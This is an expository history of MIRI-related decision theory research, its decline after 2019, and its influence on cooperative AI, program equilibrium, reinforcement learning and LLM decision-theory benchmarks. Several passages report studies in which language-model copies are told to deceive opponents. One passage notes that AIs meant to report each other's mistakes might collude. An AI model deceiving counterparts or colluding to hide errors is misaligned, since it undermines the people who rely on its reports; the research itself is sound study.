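The groups' funding and people overlapped more than their aims did. Everitt and colleagues had a grant from the Australian Research Council, but their paper began at a MIRI-sponsored workshop in Canberra, and Nate Soares commented on the paper. Armstrong held a university post and thanked MIRI and LessWrong for their help. The Foundational Research Institute, like MIRI, was a charity that depended on donors.

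While MIRI's researchers proved theorems about idealised programs, Armstrong and Oesterheld mostly argued from cases and simple sums. They could do this partly because they did not try to solve MIRI's problem of logical counterfactuals. EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, which helps to explain why it appealed to people who wanted to apply decision theory to other problems.

Neither Armstrong nor Oesterheld fully accepted EDT. Armstrong thought his theory resembled EDT more than CDT but rested on different foundations. Oesterheld stayed neutral among the theories that support cooperation between similar agents, including EDT, TDT and UDT. He defended EDT against medical cases like the smoking lesion with a version of the tickle defence, but he showed that it can go wrong in his own donation game. As a player is about to post her card, a postal worker who has become almost perfect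 at predicting these games tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so under EDT she defects. The postal worker tells every player something similar, so nearly all of them defect and the prediction comes true. Oesterheld therefore thought a player should decide by what she knew before she heard the prediction, as she would under UDT.

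## Why did the research decline after 2019?

*Timeline of decision theory* places a possible slowdown well before 2019. Its overview describes 2010 to 2012 as a time of "more progress", and its only later entry is "stagnation?", for 2012. That date fits the old mailing list, whose members had published most of their best-known ideas by then, but it fits MIRI less well, because its researchers later produced modal agents, logical induction and functional decision theory (FDT). The timeline also lists Google Scholar mentions of "decision theory", which fall from 1.13 million for 2012 to 207,000 for 2020, but the phrase is common in statistics, economics and psychology, so the count doesn't show how much such a small group produced.

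MIRI's scores for its own public research are more useful. In MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), 1 means limited progress, 3 means modest and 5 means sizable:

| Subject | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent models its world, including logical uncertainty | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| How to build a successor one can trust | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Decision theory scored 3 every year, as MIRI had predicted. Each score reflects only the year's best result, so ten modest results count the same as one. The scores therefore can't show whether people were publishing more or less.

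Decision theory research continued through 2020. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) lists several new posts on how causal decision theory (CDT) relates to evidential decision theory (EDT), including two by Paul Christiano. In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI called its recent public results in agent foundations "relatively small" compared with papers it was about to release. Two years later, MIRI (2020) named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year, and Demski described his Dutch book against CDT as a "large-ish decision theory result".

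The research was still producing new ideas in 2020, but MIRI then gradually withdrew its support. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024.

### The research directions of 2017

MIRI's leaders had started to turn to other work in 2017. That year they concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, could come earlier than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives several reasons. AI was attracting more money and talent, for instance, and AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. The change was moderate, since MIRI's staff still thought it quite likely that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But the new estimate made slow theoretical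 research look less worthwhile.

MIRI had already tried to move closer to machine learning in 2016, when it adopted a second agenda on aligning advanced machine learning systems. But it found those problems harder to make progress on than its others, and the researchers working on them left for other projects in 2017.

MIRI then put its main effort into quite different research directions, which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, traces to ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein had. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside them to reduce errors. MIRI hoped to find a method that was just as widely applicable but whose workings people could follow from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. Soares did not expect this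 software to sort pictures of cats any time soon, let alone compete with ordinary machine learning.

Soares presented the project as a new attempt to resolve old confusions. MIRI called its aim "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten, he could not think coherently about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. At twenty he could, because he had learned how from later mathematicians who had worked it out. He saw logical induction and FDT as steps of this kind, and wrote that anyone who wasn't excited by them probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

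Agent foundations continued alongside the new project, as MIRI (2017) had promised its donors. But the new project occupied three of MIRI's main decision theory authors and became the organization's largest. It was also easier to staff, because good engineers could contribute to it, whereas agent foundations had needed what Soares called a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician. MIRI (2019) reported that its research team had doubled in two years. MIRI's yearly spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to $7.7 million in 2020.

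### Private by default

MIRI had been publishing less of its research since early 2017. In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety.

One reason was the fear of helping people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, to show how large the rounding error could be. It doesn't make calculations faster, and MIRI could safely publish a discovery like that. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new idea about alignment would resemble.

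Another reason was that some researchers noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported that they could think more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Soares also doubted that outsiders gained much from half-finished work. For example, Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism, but most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

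Soares expected the policy to have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and raise money, and it would get less criticism from researchers elsewhere. He still thought the work would go faster overall. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) mentions several donors who disagreed with the policy or felt they could no longer judge whether MIRI deserved their money. MIRI could not tell how much this had hurt the fundraiser, because the price of cryptocurrency, which many of its donors held, was also low.

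### What failed in 2020

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant the search for an alternative to gradient descent that MIRI had begun in 2017, not its work on decision theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirms this by announcing cuts to the research Soares had described in 2018.

Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new.

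MIRI's leaders no longer had a plan they believed in, which affected agent foundations indirectly. MIRI reported that they were just as pessimistic about most other alignment proposals. By 2022 its spending had dropped to $5.4 million.

### The end of the team

In 2023, MIRI began to move into communications and governance. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere was going far too slowly, and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended development of the most advanced AI. MIRI announced the new strategy in 2024. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, reports that Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's operations, had become its chief executive, Soares had become its president, and the communications team was growing.

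MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave MIRI at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time.

MIRI's senior leaders considered keeping the team, either by giving it a different focus or by making it an independent group under MIRI's "fiscal sponsorship", in which an established charity receives and administers money on a group's behalf. MIRI already sponsored another research group, AI Impacts, in this way. Its leaders decided to part with the team, while praising its "stellar work".

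### Which explanations fit the evidence?

MIRI gave lack of time as its reason, and its leaders had worried about time since 2017. But this can't be the whole reason. A reader of the June newsletter pointed out that the benefit of a pause in AI development is the chance to do something useful with the extra years. MIRI wanted a pause, yet it refused even to sponsor research that could use those years. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still supported some alignment research but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. They seem to have doubted the research itself, as well as whether it could finish in time.

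There was reason to doubt that the research would succeed, since Yudkowsky and Soares still had no general account of logical counterfactuals in 2017, and logical induction had not supplied one. Progress was slow, but MIRI never announced that decision theory had failed. Someone who expected AGI in fifty years might fund a subject whose progress was rated 3 out of 5 every year, while someone who expected it in ten might not. The difficulty of the problems is therefore hard to separate from the shortage of time, and together they explain MIRI's decision better than anything else.

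A shortage of money does not explain the decline. MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million in 2020. In 2024, the year the team left, MIRI expected to finish with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Deep learning may have attracted donors to other organisations, but MIRI could have afforded to keep the team.

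Deep learning indirectly affected what people worked on. When MIRI's leaders turned away from decision theory in 2017, they chose a project meant to avoid neural networks. The success of neural networks influenced them mainly by convincing them that they had less time. Outside MIRI, deep learning may also have drawn newcomers towards systems they could experiment on, though nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have worked on decision theory.

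Demski thinks that secrecy slowed the research because people who work in secret miss the feedback that public research gets, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagreed about how much this matters (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski, 2024). He also found secret work dispiriting. The idea at MIRI was always that if the researchers came up with something good enough, something would happen, but he could not see what. Soares had foreseen the loss of feedback but expected secrecy to speed up the research overall.

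The results fit Demski's view better than Soares's prediction, because MIRI kept the details of its 2017 project private and the project failed. But this is only one case, and the project was so ambitious that it could easily have failed even if MIRI had shared the details. Secrecy also makes the decline harder to measure. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was not representative of all its research, so part of the apparent decline may reflect work that researchers did but never released.

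Another suggestion is that leading contributors such as Wei Dai moved on to other questions. This would help explain a slowdown around 2012 but not one after 2019. Dai had proposed his main theories by 2011, as a volunteer, and by 2020 MIRI had salaried researchers working on the subject. Dai also didn't drop it completely, and later listed problems that updateless decision theory leaves unsolved. Changes of focus inside MIRI mattered more. Fallenstein, Soares and Yudkowsky had written most of MIRI's case for decision theory, and in 2017 all three turned to something else. Soares and Yudkowsky were also the team's sponsors, so the team was in a weak position once they lost hope.

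### After MIRI

When Demski wrote about leaving, on 8 August 2024, he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. Discussions about the team's future, followed by job and grant applications, had taken up much of his year. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work, so he set up a page where readers could pay him directly. The highest tier was $50 a month at first, and one reader warned that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to earn a salary. Others urged him to add much higher tiers, and someone soon signed up for one at $500.

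He mainly studied "tiling agents", a topic MIRI had worked on since its early workshops. He wanted to know when an agent that can modify itself will preserve some desirable property, such as one that keeps it safe. This extends the question that first led Yudkowsky to Newcomb's problem, which was whether an agent would want to keep its own decision procedure.

The agent doesn't have to copy itself exactly. Demski explained to a reader that its successor might keep the properties that matter for safety and change everything else. But the successor may be more intelligent than the agent, so the agent can't predict everything it will do and check each action. Instead, the agent has to trust the successor on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People would be in the same position with an AI more intelligent than they are, so Demski hoped the same results would help show when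 they could justifiably trust one. Soares had mentioned in 2018 that he had solved the original version of the tiling problem while working mainly on the new directions, but Demski's version was much broader.

Demski also planned to work more openly, by writing more online and letting the public join some of his research calls.

Others tried to find the team a new home. One reader of the June newsletter at first thought MIRI was making a very bad mistake, because he believed AI systems might soon be able to speed up this kind of research and somebody should have it ready for them. After talking to the team, he decided it would be better off in its own organisation, where it could raise money and choose its own direction. He spent several weeks helping its members look for a fiscal sponsor and expected most of them to get one. But the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so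 he thought the most likely first step was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. Another reader thought this was the right way to begin, because a common agenda would be more valuable if it grew out of their separate work.

Some related research had never depended on the team. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that year on continuing work in infra-Bayesianism, for example.

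MIRI kept to its new course. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser since 2019, mainly to fund work on warning the public about superintelligence and finding ways for governments to halt its development (MIRI 2025). It still supported a small amount of alignment research by its own staff. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) puts the fundraiser's total at $3.4 million, against a goal of $6 million. Later large donations helped to roughly triple MIRI's reserves by June 2026, and it planned to spend the money on new staff and more ambitious projects. Its announcements that year included a news channel about AI and a memo on China's willingness to negotiate about AI governance.

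## What did cooperative AI and machine learning research take from this work?

While MIRI was giving up decision theory, university researchers were taking up some of the same questions. Caspar Oesterheld, who had written about cooperation with distant civilisations at the Foundational Research Institute, continued to work on these questions at Duke University and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) introduces him as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and assistant director of its Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab.

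Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that suit all of them. The field as a whole did not grow out of MIRI's work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), for example, bases its account of institutions on economics and political science. It notes that players can escape a social dilemma if something makes their conditional promises binding. This idea resembles program equilibrium, but the resemblance does not prove influence. The evidence of influence is stronger in narrower subjects, where later papers cite MIRI's papers or share authors with the older debate.

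### Cooperating by simulation

Two programs that simply run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a simple program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

Suppose two players both submit this program with ε set at 5%. The first program has a 95% chance of simulating the second, which then has a 95% chance of simulating the first again, and so on. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19, and the chance of reaching 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The chain is certain to end eventually, always with a program that cooperates without simulating the other. Every earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

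Neither player can gain by switching to another program. With the payoffs from FairBot's matches, two defectors get 1 each, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. If one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the player who switched expects

1 + 2 × (0.05 + 0.95p) − p = 1.1 + 0.9p

This is highest, at 2, when p is 1. A program that always defects gets only 1.1. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε below one half.

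Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. He shows how to turn other strategies of this kind into programs for a game that the players play only once. The programs inherit the strategies' properties, including their weaknesses. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round, and Oesterheld's program likewise loses a little because it sometimes cooperates without checking what its opponent would do.

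Oesterheld's paper cites a forum comment by Jessica Taylor that describes essentially the same program, which she called NicerBot. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that MIRI's researchers wanted such a program because they had lost the kind of cooperation that relies on Löb's theorem when they moved from proofs to probabilistic predictions. The paper describes a slightly different NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's, and notes that this program is not the best reply to itself. With ε at 5%, an opponent who cooperates 95% of the time gets full cooperation in return and earns 1 + 2 − 0.95 = 2.05, compared with 2 for always cooperating. Oesterheld's version doesn't have this flaw, because an opponent who cooperates less always gets less cooperation back.

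Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his simulation-based program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The reason is easier to see with a simpler proof-based program, which cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld's program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so the statement is true and easy to prove. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and so does Oesterheld's.

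In the interview, Filan objects that simulation is wasteful when ε is small, since an ε of 0.1% means 999 simulations on average. Oesterheld answers that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. Filan also objects that the program cooperates with CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. Oesterheld is less sure that this is a mistake if a strategic person wrote the opponent. That person might have picked a program at random from a series in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before. Anyone who exploited the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second.

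Simulation is harder to use in a game with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 95%, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and after ten rounds there are more than 600. Simulating one opponent at random keeps the number down, but a program that sees its opponent defect can't determine whether the opponent is cheating or punishing the third player.

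Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without running any simulations. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, so the simulated programs get lower counts and the process has to stop. The researchers proved that such programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the payoff the other players could hold them to. Without a shared source of randomness, simulation-based programs cannot sustain all the equilibria that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing source code.

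Cooper and colleagues cite the proof-based programs of Critch and of Barasz and colleagues as earlier attempts at the same goal. They used simulation instead because it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, but anyone who has the network can run it.

### Open-source game theory

Critch continued to work with proofs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) gave the name "open-source game theory" to the study of players who can read each other's programs. They count human institutions among these players, since one company can read another's bylaws. Their main finding is that even single games between simple designs have surprising results. They also list ten open problems.

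One of their programs, DUPOC, stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and is a FairBot that looks only for proofs up to some length. CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", sounds kinder. With a large enough limit on proof length, the results are:

| Match | Result |
|---|---|
| DUPOC against DUPOC | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD against CUPOD | Both defect |
| DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |

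The first two results follow from Löb's theorem, but the third was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), with what they call a transposition argument. A symmetry between the programs explains the result. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, each program's rule becomes the other's. Suppose DUPOC found a proof that CUPOD cooperates. The same swap would turn it into an equally long proof that DUPOC defects. But DUPOC would cooperate after finding the first proof, so the second would prove something false, which is impossible in a sound system. For the same reason, CUPOD can't find a proof that DUPOC defects. Both searches fail, and each program makes its default move.

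Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They then extended their model so that a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, instead of the other player's exact code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, both in the possible equilibria and in simulated populations where successful programs spread. A designer may not always want more cooperation, for example if two AIs are supposed to report each other's mistakes.

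The influence is easy to trace in this case. Critch attended the April 2013 MIRI workshop, and Duclaux and colleagues cite both his later work and that of Barasz and colleagues.

### Language models that write the programs

Most of this research concerns programs that people designed by hand for use in a theorem. The programs people wrote to compete with each other were cruder. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs just checked the opponent's code for a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the words these programs looked for and defected anyway.

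Language models can now both write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read them, using 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library. Each model had to predict whether a given strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a random string. Several weaker models scored close to 50% when they answered immediately and around 80% when they reasoned step by step. Models were less accurate on programs that used random numbers.

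The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. A match had ten stages. In each stage, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each copy could read its opponent's last one. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

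The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still adapted, but by rewriting their programs between stages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest copies and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. They repeated the calculation for a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for each coin, and the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. In this game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

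The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, helped support the paper. The paper cites Barasz and colleagues, Critch, and Oesterheld, but it mainly borrowed their setting. Its programs did not search for proofs, and a model that learns from its opponent's last program is playing a repeated game, where cooperation was already possible without transparency. The experiments therefore show that language models can read strategic code, but they are weak evidence that transparency by itself makes models cooperate.

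*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) stays closer to the original idea. It describes FairBot and the difficulty of using it in practice, then proposes using a language model as an approximate interpreter of the other player's program. The model's prediction of what the code will do replaces a proof.

### Making disagreements cheaper

Players who can read each other's code may still fail to agree on which of several good outcomes to choose. This problem had stopped Dai and Slepnev, and it is one source of the conflicts that worried Clifton. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist also at Carnegie Mellon, proposed a way to limit the damage without first settling who should get what. Their "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the original game would have gone, and makes at least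 one possible outcome better.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains why it is useful that a safe improvement holds however the original game would be played. Suppose you can either have Alice and Bob play chicken or give them $5 each. Which is better for them depends on how they would play chicken, and game theory doesn't determine that because chicken has several equilibria.

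Two owners might send AIs to play chicken for them, with the same payoffs as in the example of a commitment race, where each driver gets −10 in a crash. If the owners padded the cars so that each driver got only −2 in a crash, the AIs might take more risks. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each AI goes straight 10% of the time if the crash payoff is −10, and 50% of the time if it is −2. Padding the cars would therefore reduce each owner's average payoff from −0.1 to −0.5.

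The owners can avoid this by padding the cars and telling the AIs to drive as if the payoff from a crash were still −10. In the same equilibrium, the AIs still crash 1% of the time, but the payoff from a crash is now −2, so the average payoff rises to −0.02. The owners also gain if the AIs play in some other way that sometimes leads to a crash, and they lose nothing if the AIs never crash.

This assumes that the AIs drive as they would have in unpadded cars. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes more generally that players treat two games alike if the games have the same structure and neither has an action that is always worse than another. Each owner must also trust the other to give the agreed instructions, and the paper studies commitments that people can verify afterwards.

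Players who submit programs can build the improvement into the code. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls its method "renegotiation". The programs first compute the default outcome. If it is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both players.

MIRI's theories influenced work on safe Pareto improvements less than they influenced open-source game theory. The connection is mostly through Oesterheld, the use of programs that read each other, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which made safe Pareto improvements a research topic. The work also draws on ordinary game theory. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) cites earlier work by computer scientists on "disarmament games" and on the complexity of ruling out bad strategies.

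### What do reinforcement learners converge to?

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what such a system does when its rewards depend partly on what others expect it to do.

They give the example of a self-driving car whose makers let it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that the cars are timid and cut in front of them. The result of driving carefully today then depends on the car's policy as well as on today's choice.

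The learners in the paper are value-based. Each keeps an estimate of how much reward every action brings, and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. A full box is worth 10 and the other box is worth 5. On average:

- Taking one box brings 10p.
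- Taking both boxes brings 10p + 5.
- Following the whole policy brings p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But however often the learner currently takes one box, it finds that taking both earns 5 more, so it takes both more and more often and ends up earning 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, comes to estimate values accurately, and increasingly takes the action that looks best, then its policy must be "ratifiable". A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that the learner is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that stops exploring early can get stuck taking one box, but only because it no longer tests the alternative.

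Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't do this, so it keeps switching its preferred city. A learner that makes its choices less random only gradually can settle on the right mixture in a similar problem. But Bell and colleagues constructed a case in which this kind of learner doesn't settle either, because it moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close.

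The result about Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor can predict. If it predicts each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way that surprises it, the opaque box is usually full when the learner takes only that box, so the learner finds one-boxing more rewarding. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already reported that ordinary learners choose the act with the highest expected utility in its version of the problem. Neither result means that reinforcement learning is equivalent to causal or evidential decision theory. The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) showed that if an agent seeks a high score from an overseer, and that score is an expected utility, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory instead of its own.

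Bell and colleagues mention estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions as a possible remedy. Dai had made the same change in his own theory in 2010, but they do not cite him or any paper on TDT, UDT or FDT. They took Newcomb's problem from Nozick and ratifiability from academic philosophers. The evidence of a connection is that Oesterheld was a co-author, and that the Foundational Research Institute and AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, supported the project.

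By contrast, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) directly applies a theory from researchers around MIRI. It builds learning agents based on Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism and discusses Newcomb's problem as a case that both causal and evidential agents model wrongly.

### Which theory do language models prefer?

Language models' training data includes arguments about Newcomb's problem, so researchers can ask the models about it. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions for this purpose, now called DTBench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current version as 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular case. Random guessing would get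 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box, and do not count towards its score.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* used the questions about attitudes to test whether training can change which decision theory a model prefers. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. A copy that cooperated lost 1 point, and the other copy gained 2. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above average.

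Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator averages (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) ÷ 15 = 0.47 points, while each defector averages (12 × 2) ÷ 15 = 1.6. The group's average is 0.75, so training makes defection more likely, even though a group of only cooperators would average 1 and a group of only defectors would average 0. The method compares single answers while holding the rest of the group fixed, just as CDT holds the copy's choice fixed.

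The change also appeared outside the games. Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench, 24 of its answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the opposite direction.

However, the new attitude was not consistent. After training, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with none before. It never answered yes, before or after training, when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. The researchers chose an extremely simple set-up to make the effect easy to see, and they warn that ordinary training might produce a much weaker effect or override it. One reader who prefers FDT thought even FDT should probably recommend defecting in this training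 game.

When the original Kimi rejected CDT, it usually preferred theories from LessWrong, such as FDT or UDT, to EDT. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples. Few academic philosophers have adopted FDT, so the models' answers probably reflect how much people have written about it online.

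## Which ideas held up, and which were abandoned?

To judge whether an idea has held up, we can ask whether someone has proved a theorem that still stands, whether the people who proposed the idea still defend it, and whether anyone else uses it. These tests are better than checking whether a language model always picks functional decision theory (FDT), which doesn't show whether the theory is sound. The work on programs that read each other's code does best on the three tests, and none of the general theories of choice passes all of them.

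| Idea | Is there a theorem? | Do its authors defend it? | Do others use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless decision theory (TDT), 2009 | None for the theory as a whole | No. Yudkowsky ranked it below Dai's theory in 2015 | Only through FDT |
| UDT1.1, 2010 | It has a definition but no usable algorithm | Dai doubts that it is on the right track | Yes, as a starting point for amended versions |
| Proof-based choice, 2010 | Yes, where every act has a provable payoff | As a model. Slepnev always called it impractical | Mainly through modal agents |
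| Modal cooperation, 2013 | Yes, and Critch extended it to searches that stop | They claimed little beyond the theorems | Yes, in open-source game theory |
| Decision theory based on logical induction, 2016 | Yes for the probabilities, no for the choices | Garrabrant described two major obstacles in 2017 | A few people, in attempts to formalise UDT |
| FDT, 2017 | None for its claim to do best on all fair problems | Yes, in print as late as 2020 | Philosophers discuss it, but few adopt it |

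The theorems have lasted partly because their claims are modest. Slepnev's agent takes one box if its axioms are sound and the payoffs are provable, and nothing learned since 2011 changes that. LessWrong's page *Ambient decision theory* uses that name for the approach and describes it as a variant of updateless decision theory (UDT) that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's "mathematical intuition". The approach did not become a method for building agents, because most actions outside a puzzle have no provable payoff.

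### How TDT was dropped

TDT was abandoned without an announcement. In July 2009 Yudkowsky admitted that he could not get TDT agents to pay in counterfactual mugging, and the following month Dai published a theory whose agents do pay. Not paying was a serious failure by Yudkowsky's own standard, because a TDT agent that expected such offers would rewrite itself to pay, and he had rejected causal decision theory (CDT) for the same kind of instability.

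Eliezer Yudkowsky published his long paper on timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010, after Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory, but he only added a note in 2015 saying that Dai's theory dominates TDT. By 2017, he and Nate Soares had replaced TDT's treatment of observations with Dai's but kept TDT's causal graphs.

Dai doubts that the logical counterfactuals kept in FDT are necessary. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes TDT as closer to CDT and UDT as closer to evidential decision theory (EDT). It quotes Soares, who recalls that Dai wanted an approach that applies ordinary conditioning to a probability distribution over logical facts. Dai confirmed this in a comment on Julian Stastny's *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023). He had declined to co-author the FDT paper because he thought its logical counterfactuals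 might be unnecessary, and signing it would have implied that he considered FDT the best current theory or the main foundation for further research. He didn't mind people calling it a version of UDT. His August 2009 argument with Yudkowsky, about what an agent may infer from supposing that she acts differently, was therefore still unresolved in 2023.

### Dai's second thoughts

Dai also came to doubt his own theory, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) that he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track. He listed seven problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly left decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works. As far as he knew, none of them had a definitive solution.

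Two of the problems are about copies and the self. Some values are "indexical", meaning they refer to the person who holds them. Suppose a selfish woman will be copied tonight, and tomorrow one copy can give up $1 so that the other gets $100. Tonight she doesn't know which copy she will be, so she wants that copy to pay. Tomorrow the copy who has to pay won't want to, so indexical values are not reflectively consistent. UDT avoids this problem by giving the agent preferences about whole worlds, in which nobody is marked as "me", but people do seem to have indexical values. The second problem arises in cases like Sleeping Beauty, where UDT, like Armstrong's theory, treats disputes about belief as disputes about how much copies value each other. Dai was not sure that this was right, or where such preferences should come from. He added in the discussion that people don't have a good record of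 solving ethical problems either.

Three more problems involve other agents. Commitment races can take place in "logical time", the order in which agents work things out, and Dai saw no clear way to make the most obvious kind of logical updatelessness work. A few CDT agents hidden in a population that mostly follows TDT or UDT do better than the majority, as his 2009 game had shown. Game theory in general is also more confusing under UDT than anything CDT agents have to deal with.

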